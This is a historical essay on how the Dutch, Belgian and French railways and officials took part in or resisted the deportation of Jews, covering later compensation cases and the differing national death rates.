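### The strike of September 1944

On 17 September 1944 Allied airborne troops landed in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government in London called on railway workers to strike. They stopped work throughout the country. Savenije and Vastenhout call it the only railway strike of this size in Europe.

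Staff of the Dutch railways (NS) did not join the strikes of February 1941 or April–May 1943. During the second, their superiors acted at once against an employee who had sent a telex calling for a stoppage. The railway never stopped work over the deportation trains, and the last one from Westerbork left four days before the railway strike of September 1944 began.

The strike forced the Germans to run the trains themselves, with crews from the Reichsbahn, the German state railway, and about a thousand Dutch volunteers. They kept some traffic moving, which suggests that they could also have found crews for the deportation trains if Dutch railway workers had refused those but kept driving the rest. Finding crews would have been even easier in Belgium, where 28 convoys ran in two years.

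NS, the Dutch railway company, had some 32,000 employees. Its main leverage was that the Germans depended on it to carry coal, goods and troops. A credible threat to stop that traffic would have given the Germans a reason to negotiate about the deportation trains. The directors never made such a threat, so nobody can know how the Germans would have responded.

People expected the strike to last a few weeks, but it went on until May 1945, and some 30,000 railway workers, many of them in hiding, needed financial support. The Germans retaliated by blocking food shipments to the west of the country for several weeks. About 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, although historians still debate how much the strike contributed to it.

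A strike in 1942 would have been much harder than the one in 1944, when the workers had an order from the exiled government in London and expected the Allies to arrive soon. In 1942 the government had not asked them to stop the deportation trains, and no liberation was in sight. At a parliamentary inquiry after the war, NS directors relied on the government's silence to shift most of the responsibility to it.

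A statement by Willem Hupkes, the acting head of NS, weakens that defence. In March 1944 he told German officials that the state had certain rights as shareholder, but that the directors were responsible for the company and therefore had "everything to say". After the war the directors sat on the company's own purge committee and did not have to answer to it. They presented the strike as the natural result of a spirit of resistance that had existed from the start. Hupkes also objected when the historian A.J.C. Rüter wrote of "loyal cooperation", although the directors had themselves used the word "loyal". His objection helped to delay Rüter's book until 1960.

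### The French cases

In May 1944 SNCF carried Georges Lipietz, his half-brother and two other relatives from Toulouse to Paris in cattle wagons, on their way to the Drancy camp. They were still there when it was liberated that August. In June 2006 the administrative court in Toulouse ordered SNCF to pay €12,500 to the half-brother and €7,500 to Georges's heirs for the conditions of the journey. It also found the French state liable, and the state did not appeal.

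SNCF appealed the judgment. Shortly before the ruling, the family's lawyer, Rouquette (2007), in *Réponse aux observations complémentaires de la SNCF après réouverture des débats*, challenged the documents the company had produced after six years of litigation and its position on the liability of a requisitioned party. In parliament, Bouvard criticised the judgment in *Question écrite n° 102342*, estimating that it could cost the state €1.5 billion and complaining that it failed to acknowledge the many railwaymen who had joined the resistance.

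The appeal court in Bordeaux annulled the award against SNCF in March 2007, ruling that administrative courts had no jurisdiction over the claim (Le Nouvel Observateur, *La cour administrative d'appel de Bordeaux annule la condamnation de la SNCF*, 2007). The Conseil d'État (2007), France's highest administrative court, rejected the family's appeal that December. SNCF won on jurisdiction, so neither ruling settled whether it had acted wrongly.

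Another claimant, Madeleine Hoffman-Glemane, sued the state and SNCF over her father, whom the Germans deported on the first train from France in March 1942. In an opinion on her case, the Conseil d'État (2009) recognised the state's responsibility for acts that had helped the deportations and that the Germans had not directly compelled. But it held that French measures since 1945 had already compensated victims as far as possible. This left claimants little chance of winning further damages in the French administrative courts.

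Survivors in the United States had more success through politics. Under a December 2014 agreement, France paid $60 million for deportees who had been ineligible for its own compensation schemes, and for their families. In return, the American government agreed to protect France and SNCF from further claims in the United States. The money came from the French state, and SNCF has still not paid damages under a final court judgment.

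### The Dutch payments

The Dutch railway company NS apologised in 2005 but did not agree to pay individuals until November 2018. Salo Muller, a former physiotherapist at the football club Ajax whose parents the Nazis had murdered, had campaigned for individual payments for years. A committee under Job Cohen, a former mayor of Amsterdam, designed the scheme and took applications from August 2019 to August 2020.

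The final report of the Commissie Individuele Tegemoetkoming Slachtoffers WOII Transporten NS (2021) counts 7,791 applications and 5,498 awards, worth €43,877,500 in total:

| Recipient | Amount per deportee | Awards |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor | €15,000 | 804 |
| Widow or widower | €7,500 | 261 |
| Children, if the eldest still living was born before 8 May 1945 | €7,500, shared | 3,088 |
| Children, if the eldest still living was born later | €5,000, shared | 1,345 |

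The committee called the payments a moral gesture, because no sum could compensate for the suffering. NS had limited the scheme to Jews, Roma and Sinti whom it had transported as part of a genocide. The committee therefore rejected 317 applications concerning people deported for other reasons, including some Jewish resistance fighters whom the Germans had clearly arrested for resistance work. It rejected another 120 because the journeys took place after the strike began, when NS was no longer running the trains.

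The scheme's largest gap was for victims who had left no close family. Some 20,000 children were deported from the Netherlands to the extermination camps, and NS paid nothing to individuals on their behalf. It gave €5 million to four memorial sites, partly to recognise people the scheme left out. It is also financing a full study of its wartime role, which NIOD's *The Dutch Railways during World War II* lists as running from 2024 to 2026.

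### Belgium since 2019

The Belgian parliament asked for an inquiry in April 2019, and Wouters presented his report in December 2023. The government then asked twelve experts to recommend what should follow. Their report of January 2025 proposed an official SNCB apology, better access to archives, and money for education and remembrance.

It did not recommend individual payments. One member, a judge whose parents had survived the Holocaust, refused to endorse it, according to Ynetnews' *Belgium refuses to compensate Auschwitz survivors deported via national trains*.

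TripByTrip's *NMBS / SNCB to apologize for involvement in WWII deportation transports* (2025) reports that the government endorsed thirty recommendations on 11 April 2025, and that the SNCB intended to apologise. The government's own announcement, news.belgium.be's *Rapport relatif à la SNCB et les déportations* (2025), states instead that ministers "took note" of the recommendations and asked the transport minister to prepare their implementation, including the budget and legal questions. In March 2026 the railway museum in Brussels had an exhibition on the company's wartime role. Simon Gronowski, who escaped from the twentieth convoy as a child, spoke to students there.

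### Requisitioned carrier or paid contractor?

In its defence, SNCF says it had no effective control over its operations under the occupation, according to Jewish News' *Netherlands’ rail company to pay reparations to Holocaust survivors*. Critics of the railways point to the invoices and the lack of protest.

The invoices do not prove that a company acted willingly, since the Hague Regulations provided for payment and a company under compulsion could still send a bill. But the directors had legal grounds to object, because articles 52 and 53 did not cover the removal of civilians.

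The defence that it lacked control fits SNCF better than NS, whose directors had cooperated in order to stay in charge. The SNCB falls somewhere in between, since German managers ran its central workshops but the company operated the trains. In The Brussels Times' *How Belgium's railways fuelled the Nazi war machine*, Wouters argues that Rulot had no choice but to cooperate in 1940 and was legally obliged to do so. He still thinks Rulot should at least have tried to negotiate and to refuse German military trains, because accepting them led directly to the deportation trains. By 1942 Rulot also had more authority and a clearer idea of what was at stake.

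The failure to object is therefore the more serious charge. Wouters found only one protest by a Belgian authority against a deportation train. In April 1943 Gaston Schuind, the secretary-general of justice, wrote to the military administration about the small children and old people due to leave on the twentieth convoy, pointing out that the elderly could hardly be going to Germany to work. The train left anyway. Schuind had no control over the railways. The Germans needed Rulot's cooperation every day, so they would have had more reason to listen to a protest from him.

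## Why did a larger share of Jews die in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France?

Trains carried Jews to the German border from all three countries, but the Netherlands lost a far larger share of its Jewish population than Belgium or France. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, an essay on the Anne Frank House's website, estimate that 74 per cent of Jews in the Netherlands died (about 104,000 of 140,000), compared with 38 per cent in Belgium (25,000 of 66,000) and 25 per cent in France (80,000 of 320,000).

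Historians call the higher Dutch death rate the Dutch paradox. Before the war, antisemitism was weaker in the Netherlands than in France. The Amsterdam strike of February 1941 was the only mass public protest by non-Jews against deportation during the Holocaust, according to de Haan (2010), in *Imperialism, Colonialism and Genocide*. The French government had its own anti-Jewish programme, yet three quarters of the Jews in France survived.

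### Belgium's two death rates

The Dutch death toll of 104,000 is slightly higher than the usual 102,000 because Griffioen and Zeller include suicides and people who died in Dutch camps, in hiding or while fleeing towards Switzerland or Spain. The Belgian rate is less certain, and some historians put it at about half. *Gif laten wij niet voortbestaan* (Croes and Tammes, 2004) gives a survival rate of about 45 per cent for Belgium, whereas *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) gives 60 per cent.

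Estimates of Belgium's death rate probably differ because of the Jews who fled the country in May 1940. In *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas*, Griffioen and Zeller (1998) start from 65,696 Jews in Belgium when the Germans invaded. About 20,000 fled and many came back, but a German census that November counted only 52,000. Dividing the 25,000 dead by this smaller population gives a death rate of 48 per cent. Using the May 1940 population instead, and adding to the dead about 6,000 Jews from Belgium whom the Germans deported from France, gives 47 per cent. The Netherlands still has the highest rate, but the gap with Belgium shrinks from 36 percentage points to about 26.

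Some historians once saw this flight as the main reason for the gap, because they believed that 90,000 Jews had lived in Belgium before the invasion and that many had escaped for good. Using the corrected population figure, Griffioen and Zeller conclude that no more than 6,000 escaped for good. Even if the Germans had murdered all of them, Belgium's death rate would have been below 50 per cent.

### What the police arrests explain

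Regular local police arrested two in three deportees in France, one in four in the Netherlands and one in six in Belgium. If their compliance had decided the outcome, France would have had the highest death rate instead of the lowest. But these shares are hard to compare, because the Germans deported such different proportions of each community. Arrests per head of the Jewish population are a better measure:

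| | Netherlands | Belgium | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jews in May 1940 | 140,000 | 66,000 | 320,000 |
| Deaths | 104,000 | 25,000 | 80,000 |
| Arrests by regular local police | 26,000 | 4,300 | about 49,000 |
| Arrests by regular local police, per 100 Jews | 19 | 7 | 15 |
| Remaining deaths, per 100 Jews | 56 | 31 | 10 |

The arrest figures come from EHRI. The French number is a minimum, equal to 61 per cent of the dead, and includes people who died in French-run camps. Some of the people Dutch and Belgian police arrested survived, so the last row is slightly too low for those countries.

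Measured this way, the Dutch police arrested a larger share of the Jewish population than the French police did. EHRI attributes almost a third of the gap in death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium to the police, since the difference of 12 arrests per 100 Jews is about a third of the difference in deaths. By the same calculation, the police account for only about 3 points of the 49-point gap between the Netherlands and France.

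Even if the regular Dutch police had arrested nobody and nobody had taken their place, about 78,000 Jews, or 56 per cent of those in the Netherlands, would have died. That is a higher death rate than in Belgium or France. The Germans would still have caught many of the 26,000 victims whom these police arrested, for instance by using the Dutch Nazi units that took over from reluctant policemen in the autumn of 1942.

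This doesn't measure routine compliance as a whole, because registry clerks and train crews contributed to far more deaths than the police arrests did.

### Comparing towns instead of countries

The three countries differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them offers little chance of separating one cause from another. Croes and Tammes instead compared municipalities within the Netherlands. Municipalities had listed their Jewish residents for the German authorities in 1941 and 1942, and many kept a copy. Croes and Tammes found or reconstructed lists for 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents, covering 126,619 of 140,001 Jewish residents. They checked these names against *In Memoriam*, a book that records Jews from the Netherlands who died, and counted anyone missing from it as a survivor.

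The researchers used a computer to match people by date of birth and the first two letters of their names, so a single typing error could cause a victim to be counted as a survivor. Such errors probably explain why the survival rate they calculated, 29.6 per cent, was 2.5 points above the accepted national figure. They saw no sign that the errors affected some towns more than others.

Among Dutch municipalities with at least a hundred Jews, the share of Jews who survived ranged from 12 per cent in Winschoten, in the north-east, to 68 per cent in Blaricum, a village south-east of Amsterdam. It was 24 per cent in Rotterdam, 25 per cent in Amsterdam, 35 per cent in The Hague and 46 per cent in the city of Utrecht.

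To explain the differences, the researchers used a statistical model that estimates the effects of individual traits, municipalities and German police districts together. Croes reports that in the 47 municipalities with at least a hundred Jews, fewer Jews survived where more of the local policemen were pro-German, measured by how many lost their jobs in the post-war purge. Because this measure reflects sympathy with the occupier, or conduct bad enough for dismissal, we can learn little from it about the effect of policemen who obeyed without enthusiasm and kept their jobs.

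The evidence on mayors is weaker. Croes and Tammes found that fewer Jews survived under National Socialist mayors when they tested this factor alone, and de Haan cites that result as proof of the harm collaboration did. The effect was no longer significant in their full model. The Germans were more likely to install a National Socialist mayor where there was a large Jewish community, so these towns differed from the rest in other ways.

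The model's findings also did not support the idea that Dutch deference to authority led to more deaths. The researchers measured obedience by comparing the number of Christians in each municipality with the votes for the Christian parties, which the clergy expected them to support. More Jews survived where the Christian population as a whole was more obedient in this sense. But voting as a minister or priest advises is very different from carrying out an official order, so the result is only weak evidence about role obedience among clerks and policemen.

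Croes distrusts national averages because they hide this local variation and lead historians to generalise from Amsterdam, where more than half of the country's Jews lived. De Haan adds that Amsterdam's toll was similar to Antwerp's. But Amsterdam does not explain the national gap, because the survival rate in the other municipalities, calculated from Croes and Tammes's figures, was about 36 per cent, still far below the Belgian rate.

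### The freedom of the German police

Griffioen and Zeller see the power of the Sipo-SD as the main reason for the high death toll in the Netherlands. In March 1942 Rauter told Frederiks at the interior ministry that Dutch Jews no longer came under the Dutch civil service and that the Germans would tolerate no more interventions on their behalf. Frederiks protested privately and stayed in office. In Belgium, Reeder's military administration kept control of anti-Jewish policy. In early 1943 it postponed deportations from Jewish orphanages, hospitals and old people's homes, while the Germans in the Netherlands were emptying such institutions one after another.

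Croes and Tammes found that the Sipo-SD's commander, Wilhelm Harster, supervised its regional offices only loosely. There was large-scale corruption in the 's-Hertogenbosch office, and the Groningen office was the most violent in its interrogations. This still fits Griffioen and Zeller's argument about the Sipo-SD's freedom, which requires only that nobody outside the German police could restrain it.

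The form of German rule probably does not fully explain the higher death rate in the Netherlands. Norway also had a Reich commissioner, but more than half of its Jews escaped.

### Complete registers

The historian Hans Blom, who began the modern Dutch debate in the 1980s, gave particular weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, with its almost complete population registers and hard-to-forge identity cards. Croes objects that town halls registered Jews equally thoroughly across the country, yet survival varied from town to town. He concludes that registration cannot explain the low national survival rate.

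This goes too far. The variation between Dutch towns shows that registration did not make death certain, but good registers could still have lowered everyone's chances of survival, in Blaricum as well as in Winschoten. Because all Dutch towns had good registers, this could help explain why survival differed between countries, even though it cannot explain why it differed between the towns.

The Belgian census is a stronger reason to doubt that more complete lists explain the higher Dutch death rate. It counted 52,000 Jews and missed only about 2,000, so the Belgian lists were nearly as complete as the Dutch ones. The lists probably stayed useful for longer in the Netherlands, because more people remained at the addresses on them.

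### From the February strike to the exemptions

In early 1941 Dutch Nazis provoked riots in Amsterdam with secret support from local German officials. After an incident involving German police at a Jewish-owned ice-cream parlour, Rauter ordered the arrest of more than 400 young Jewish men. German police seized them brutally in front of many non-Jews. The underground Communist Party called a strike, which began on 25 February and spread to Haarlem, Hilversum and Utrecht before the Germans crushed it the next day. The Germans sent most of the arrested men to the Mauthausen concentration camp, and all but one of the group died.

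Griffioen and Zeller argue that the occupiers learned from the strike to avoid open violence against Jews in the Netherlands. When the deportations began, they relied more on written call-ups, threats and false promises. In Belgium, the occupiers carried out violent roundups in August and September 1942, and most of the remaining Jews went into hiding. That December, Reeder reported to Berlin that deporting them would be very difficult.

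If this is right, a protest against the persecution helped push the Germans towards a method that worked better. Some local evidence links early violence to survival. In September 1941 the Germans carried out raids in the east of the Netherlands, and the historian Marjolein Schenkel, whose work Croes cites, thinks the raids led Jews and non-Jews there to take precautions sooner. About half of the Jews of Enschede and Hengelo, the two main towns she studied, survived.

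Temporary exemptions were the most effective of the false promises. The Germans introduced them in September 1942, and by December 46,000 people had one. The Germans then gradually withdrew most of the exemptions and arrested the holders at home. In January 1943 they opened a second transit camp at Vught, which they presented as a labour camp.

From March to July 1943, trains took more than 34,000 Jews from the Netherlands to the Sobibor extermination camp, where all but 18 died. Far fewer trains were leaving Belgium and France at the time. De Haan cites Blom's argument that the German decision to continue these transports would by itself explain the difference between the Netherlands and Belgium. Without those deaths, the Dutch death rate would have been about 50 per cent, which would close two thirds of the gap with Belgium, or nearly all of it using the higher figure for the Belgian rate.

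But the Germans also had to find people to put on the trains. Trains were available for Belgium again in January 1943, according to EHRI, but by then the police there mostly had to track down people in hiding. In the Netherlands, the police could still find thousands of Jews at their registered addresses, many of whom had trusted an exemption to protect them.

Croes doubts that exemptions mattered much outside Amsterdam. In November 1942, 28,800 exemption holders lived in the city and 12,800 elsewhere. But these numbers equal about 36 per cent of Amsterdam's 1941 Jewish population and 21 per cent of the Jewish population elsewhere, so exemptions may well have influenced people in other towns too. His better argument is that survival was just as low in Rotterdam, where the Jewish Council could protect only a few people. Moreover, from September 1942 about half of the Jews called up in Amsterdam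 refused to report, although they risked being sent to Mauthausen.

The Jewish Council of Amsterdam, which the Germans set up in February 1941, handed out many of the exemptions. The German police in the city controlled it directly, and it had almost no room to negotiate. In Belgium, the German police shared control of the equivalent body with the military administration, and the one in France formally answered to a French office. The historian Dan Michman, whose work de Haan summarises, compares the Dutch council to those in occupied Poland, which existed to carry out German orders.

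The council's weakness made deception easier, but its cooperation was not unique to the Netherlands. The Belgian association also helped to call people up for deportation, and in both countries a large share of those called up stayed away. The countries differed more in what happened when these people needed somewhere to hide.

### Places to hide

The draft for work in Germany, which began in October 1942, drove many Belgians and Frenchmen into hiding, and the networks that helped them could also help Jews. Similar networks developed in the Netherlands only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans stepped up forced labour there. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews in the Netherlands.

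Some historians also attribute the higher death rate to the landscape, because the Netherlands had no mountains or large forests to hide in. Griffioen and Zeller reply that 200,000 to 300,000 Dutch people hid from mid-1943. Croes points out that better terrain might still have saved some Jews who found no refuge. But the fact that so many people hid later suggests that hiding places were scarce in 1942 largely because too few people were organised to provide them.

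Croes also rejects the picture of Dutch Jews as passive. He estimates that at least 28,000 went into hiding, many of them in 1942, and that about as many hid in Belgium. Those in hiding made up around 40 per cent of the Jewish population in Belgium, but only 20 per cent in the Netherlands.

Most Jews in Belgium were immigrants or refugees, and many of them had experienced persecution before, which may have made them quicker to hide. Tammes studied more than 77,000 Jews in Amsterdam in *Surviving the Holocaust* (2017). According to Burzlaff's *Silence and Small Gestures* (2022), he found that immigrants, particularly Poles, had a better chance of surviving because they were more likely to hide or flee. But experience of persecution was not always enough, since Croes found no difference in survival between German and Dutch Jews in the Netherlands as a whole.

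Croes attributes the high Dutch death toll to the ferocity of the hunt for Jews in hiding. He estimates that the Germans and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of them in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. In Amsterdam a group of 54 Dutch Nazis, the Henneicke Column, arrested about 8,370 Jews for bounties, though nobody knows how many of these had been in hiding. Griffioen and Zeller consider 12,000 too high because it includes people arrested for offences such as breaking the curfew. They think the hunters caught about a third of those in hiding.

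Even by Croes's figures, the hunt explains only a limited part of the gap between the countries. If the hunters in the Netherlands had caught the same proportion as in Belgium, roughly 27 per cent, about 4,300 more people would have escaped arrest, lowering the Dutch death rate by three percentage points. Croes suspects the true number of arrests was several thousand higher, which could raise the effect to about five points.

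The hunt for Jews mattered more for differences in survival within the Netherlands. Relative to the number of Jews in its area, the Amsterdam office of the Sipo-SD caught ten times as many as the Maastricht office. In the province of Utrecht, the Germans left most of the work to a special branch of Dutch detectives and supervised them only loosely. The detectives let many Jews go, sometimes for money, and half of the province's Jews survived. The results of the statistical model are less clear. Survival was lower in the moderately active police districts than in the most active ones, and with only seven districts it is hard to tell why.

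### Vichy's slowdown

A smaller share of Jews died in France mainly because Pétain and Laval decided in September 1942 to suspend large-scale arrests, after the large roundups of July and August. Pierre-Marie Théas, the bishop of Montauban, had protested in a letter read in churches on 30 August that Jews were leaving for an unknown destination "with the prospect of the gravest dangers". The United States also put pressure on Vichy, and Pétain and Laval feared losing what political support they had left.

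Dutch churches also protested, but this did not slow the deportations. Protests had more effect in France because they reached a government whose cooperation the Germans still needed. The German police chiefs there wanted French help against the resistance and could not risk disrupting an economy that contributed heavily to the German war effort. Himmler backed their decision not to press the French government on deportations.

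The suspension was incomplete, as the arrest of Greek Jews in Paris that November showed. But Vichy held up the deportations again in 1943, when the Germans wanted it to strip Jewish immigrants of their French citizenship. The negotiations lasted for months, and the ambitious deportation plans for March to June failed. After Vichy refused in August, the German police hunted Jews with the help of small French fascist groups, but had too few men for large operations. Jews in the south had never had to wear the star, and by then extensive networks existed to hide them.

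This is why the number of deaths that did not depend on French police is so low, about 10 per 100 Jews. EHRI concludes that the Germans deported significantly more people with Vichy's help than they could have alone, so the low number doesn't show that collaboration protected the Jews of France. The Germans needed the French police as much in July as in September, so the Vichy government could have used the same leverage before the Vel d'Hiv roundup.

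By the summer of 1942 no Dutch official could have done what Laval did that September, because Rauter commanded the police and Frederiks had lost his influence. The secretaries-general would have had to refuse earlier, while the Germans still depended on them to dismiss and register Jews. After that, refusal was up to individual mayors and policemen.

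## What happened to officials who refused?

Few officials openly refused an anti-Jewish order or resigned over one. Others disobeyed in secret, by warning people, working slowly or falsifying papers. They usually suffered less for it and often did more to help the people in danger. Secret disobedience is also much harder to verify, because officials had good reason to claim it after the war.

### Open refusal

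In late August 1942, during the roundup in the unoccupied zone of France, police in the Lyon region arrested 1,016 foreign Jews and took them to a camp at Vénissieux. General Pierre Robert de Saint-Vincent, the military governor of Lyon, refused to lend the prefect his troops. According to Yad Vashem France's *L'exemplarité du général Pierre Robert de Saint Vincent* (2020), he did not want his soldiers to escort people to certain death. *Vichy Persecution of Jews*, a newspaper report from that September in Papers Past, instead describes the order as one to arrest Jews, and says Laval dismissed him. He lost his post at once and hid until the liberation of Lyon two years later. He already had links to the resistance inside the army, so his refusal may not have been his only reason to hide.

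The prefect managed without the troops, and 545 of the prisoners left for Drancy. The other 471, including 108 children, avoided the transport through rescue efforts inside the camp, where relief workers and officials screened prisoners for exemptions. One of the screeners remembered that the region's police intendant seemed to favour releases and mostly just asked for checks. But when the relief workers pleaded for every prisoner, he objected that he had orders from Vichy. He said that anyone who took a government's pay and didn't carry out its orders was a "salopard" (a bastard). His leniency probably helped more people than the general's refusal did, although he also carried out the order against the 545 who were sent to Drancy.

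The best-known refusal in the Netherlands took place in the northern village of Grootegast. On 9 March 1943 the local gendarmes received an order to arrest the area's remaining Jews (seven people, according to Glatt's *Today in history*, 2016) and take them to Groningen station. Yad Vashem's *Henk Drogt* describes how the gendarmes first tried to delay by claiming that the Jews were ill and producing a doctor's statement. When their superiors insisted, they refused. The superiors questioned them separately, threatened them with a concentration camp and gave them time to reconsider, then took their weapons and sent them to the camp at Vught.

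Accounts disagree on how many men refused. Bakker counts four, two of whom later died in camps in Germany, while Glatt gives 11 and The Jerusalem Post 12. It is also unclear whether the refusal helped the seven Jews. Drogt escaped before the arrests and joined a resistance group. The Germans caught him that August and executed him in April 1944. A prison register lists him as a "policeman, refused to arrest Jews". But he had also helped to smuggle Allied airmen, and the Germans could have executed him for that even if he had never refused an order.

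IJnto de Boer, the gendarmes' regional police president, was a Dutch Nazi and belonged to the Germanic SS, according to EHRI's *Boer, Y. de, lid Politiestandaard van de Germaansche SS*. Six days after the Grootegast order, he criticised policemen under his command who refused to help with deportations.

A much larger protest had collapsed in Utrecht the month before. Six policemen told their chief, G.J. Kerlen, they would refuse to fetch Jews for the German police. Kerlen threatened them with dismissal and gave the whole force until noon the next day to declare any objections. About 180 men objected. He then called a meeting and persuaded all but fifteen to back down. Most of the fifteen immediately went into hiding. Two colleagues arrested one of them, a former police union chairman, and handed him to the Sipo-SD.

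Bakker lists several other policemen who openly opposed the arrests:

| Date | Officer | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | Inspector Jan van den Oever, Amsterdam | Dishonourable dismissal |
| November–December 1942 | Police commissioners of Tiel and Velp, chief constables of Elst and Nunspeet, a senior constable in Kampen | Dismissal |
| March 1943 | Inspector J.W. von Meyenfeldt, Amsterdam, who urged colleagues to stop taking part in roundups | Went into hiding |
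| March 1943 | Inspector O.W. van der Wal, Leiden, who refused to help empty a Jewish orphanage | Arrest, later release |

### Resignation

J.A.H.J.S. Bruins Slot, the mayor of Adorp in the province of Groningen, resigned in 1941 because he had concluded that he would have to help with unacceptable measures if he stayed. Bakker mentions no punishment. By resigning, Bruins Slot avoided taking part in the deportations, but the town hall continued to work.

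L. Rasterhoff, a municipal secretary who later became mayor of Sneek, chose to stay instead. He believed he should remain as long as he could warn people, steal official stamps, hide weapons and intercept letters from informers. Bakker, however, knows of no major effects from the mayors' secret resistance. Frederiks at the interior ministry also advised mayors to stay, but for the sake of the administration.

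### Warnings

The police office for foreigners in Nancy, in eastern France, had registered the city's foreign Jews, drawn up the lists and handed out the yellow stars. The authorities planned to arrest 350 to 385 of them on 19 July 1942, just after the Vel d'Hiv roundup. Eight policemen, led by the head of the office, Édouard Vigneron, warned the people who were to be arrested. The police caught only 32 or 33 of them, fewer than one in ten, whereas police in Paris had caught about a third of the adults they were looking for. The Germans deported those caught in Nancy to Auschwitz, and none returned.

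Perrin's thesis on disobedience in wartime Nancy, *La transgression dans les années noires* (2018), calls this the only collective disobedience by a French police service. The policemen could warn so many people because they had registered the families themselves and knew who they were. That earlier compliance had also put the families in danger.

Hubert Landes, the police chief of Vabre in southern France, also changed his behaviour after his men took part in a mass arrest in another town. He decided never to let this happen again, and when another roundup approached a year later, he warned the Jews whom the police were about to arrest. Many hid or joined the resistance, according to The Algemeiner's *Police Chief From Small Town in France to Be Named Righteous* (2021). More senior officials gave warnings too. Yad Vashem's *Righteous Among the Nations in France* includes one of them, Camille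 Ernst, an administrator in Montpellier whose duties included the local police.

In September 1942, the gendarmes at Bedum, in the same Dutch province as Grootegast, received an order to arrest the Meijers, a married couple who were the village's only Jews. Two of the gendarmes warned them in time, according to the local history Spanvis. Their commander hated the Dutch Nazi party and had people warned before other arrests. Unlike the men of Grootegast, these gendarmes never had to tell a superior that they would disobey.

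In Norway, too, a few policemen warned families in the autumn of 1942. A warning was especially valuable there because people could escape to Sweden, but it had to reach them before the State Police did.

### Slowness and false papers

Officials could also obstruct the persecution by not reporting a crime. In the autumn of 1942 a resistance group led by Theo Dobbe needed documents for Jews in hiding. Dobbe and a friend went to the town hall at Huizum, in Friesland, disguised as inspectors of the population registers, and stole many blank identity cards. The mayor covered up the theft. The group then went to nearby Joure dressed as gendarmes and made an official hand over ration cards and other papers.

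As the rules required, the mayor of Joure reported the theft to the national detective service, ordered an investigation and offered a reward. Dozens of tips came in. Meershoek (1999) describes the consequences in *Dienaren van het gezag*, a study of the Amsterdam police. Detectives found the group's hiding place and papers showing where Dobbe had hidden Jews. Police arrested at least seven Jews, five of whom died in extermination camps. The person who had sheltered them was sent to the camp at Vught. Police also arrested a village constable who had helped Dobbe, after the car's owner named him.

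The Joure mayor may not have known that Jews were involved, but there were many signs that the resistance had carried out the raid. Reporting ration fraud was a routine duty, and his report led the police to people in hiding, while his colleague at Huizum protected such people by doing nothing.

Officials with access to blank forms and stamps could make false papers almost indistinguishable from real ones. The Nancy policemen were already doing this before the roundup, each more or less in secret from the others. Jacqueline Picard, an 18-year-old clerk at the Treasury office in the same city, made about fifty identity cards, mainly for people avoiding forced labour. When she came under suspicion, her superiors moved her to Paris and kept her off the staff list. Vincent Azéma, the mayor of Banyuls on the Spanish border, gave refugees ration cards and a kind of identity document, according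 to *French Individuals Who Rescued or Aided Jews*.

### What refusal cost

In France, officials who refused usually risked their careers. *Désobéir pour sauver* (2020), an exhibition by the French veterans' office (ONAC), cites a law of July 1940 that let the government dismiss any official whose work it found unsatisfactory. On 22 August 1942, just before the roundup in the south, Bousquet told the prefects to report officials whose "indiscretions, passivity or ill will" had made their task harder. But officials who disobeyed in secret could easily escape punishment. In June 1943, almost a year after the Nancy warnings, the regional police intendant still rated Marcel Gaillot, one of the eight, "excellent" in every respect.

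Both Gaillot and Vigneron lost their posts at some point, since the authorities reinstated them after the liberation. Gaillot's warnings are unlikely to have been the reason he lost his, because he also organised armed resistance, which was much more dangerous. Some of the French policemen the exhibition honours died after the Germans deported them.

Penalties in the Netherlands became harsher over time. The policemen who refused in 1942 mostly lost their jobs, while several of those who refused in 1943 went to prison or a camp. There were exceptions, such as Van der Wal, who was released. Another policeman who refused, O.P. Rozemeijer, was arrested later and died at Buchenwald in 1945. The Germans also arrested two professors, Cleveringa and Telders, who had openly opposed the removal of Jewish colleagues. Telders died in a concentration camp shortly before the liberation.

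The Germans never punished the Brussels mayors for refusing to hand out the yellow star in 1942. Refusing was far more dangerous in Norway by 1943. In August of that year, the occupation authorities executed Gunnar Eilifsen, a police officer who had refused to arrest young women for failing to report for labour service.

High rank gave officials some protection, mainly when the Germans needed their cooperation. Laval refused in August 1943 and came to no harm, while Saint-Vincent lost his command for refusing Laval's own government. A constable had much less to bargain with. In *Verlengstuk van de bezetters*, a review of a book on the Dutch police, Meyers writes that a policeman with doubts could expect no support from his superiors or his union, or, in the first half of the war, from the government in exile.

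Obeying also became riskier as a German defeat grew more likely. In September 1943 the BBC warned French policemen that they could lose their lives after the liberation if they helped with the persecution, according to JTA's *French Police Warned in BBC Broadcast Not to Participate in Persecution* (1943). That same month a member of the Dutch resistance shot Kerlen dead. Rauter estimated that about 600 Dutch policemen went into hiding between July 1943 and February 1944, too late to help most of the country's Jews.

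### How reliable is the evidence?

After the liberation, a policeman under investigation could save his career by showing that he had warned people or worked slowly. The purge files that Joly used for Paris are therefore more reliable where other people also testified. Joly told CNRS News that statements by victims and concierges were often damning.

The Nancy case also rests largely on testimony. Perrin found no explicit account of the warnings in the departmental archives and could not obtain the men's personnel files. But the gap between planned and actual arrests is hard to explain unless many people had advance notice.

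Honours for rescuers have a different bias, towards rescues that succeeded. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had recognised 54 French policemen and gendarmes as "Righteous Among the Nations" by September 2009. ONAC notes that almost all of these cases began with Jews who had been saved. Survivors had less reason than the policemen to exaggerate, but when a warning failed, often nobody survived to report it. Flap and colleagues similarly note that the Germans destroyed some early Dutch resistance groups so completely that people forgot them.

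Unlike some others, Picard did not overstate what she had done. More than seventy years later, she told Perrin that she had never felt like a member of the resistance. Van den Oever, who had lost his job for openly refusing, returned to the Amsterdam police after the war. He soon left because he was barely tolerated, perhaps because he reminded his colleagues that they could have refused too.

### Would someone worse have taken over?

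Many officials argued that if they refused, a Nazi or a more willing colleague would take their place, and sometimes this happened. In Belgium, Vossen was removed and his successor, Romsée, ordered the stamping of Jews' identity cards. At Banyuls, an opponent of refugees replaced Azéma. The Germans also installed mayors they had chosen in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

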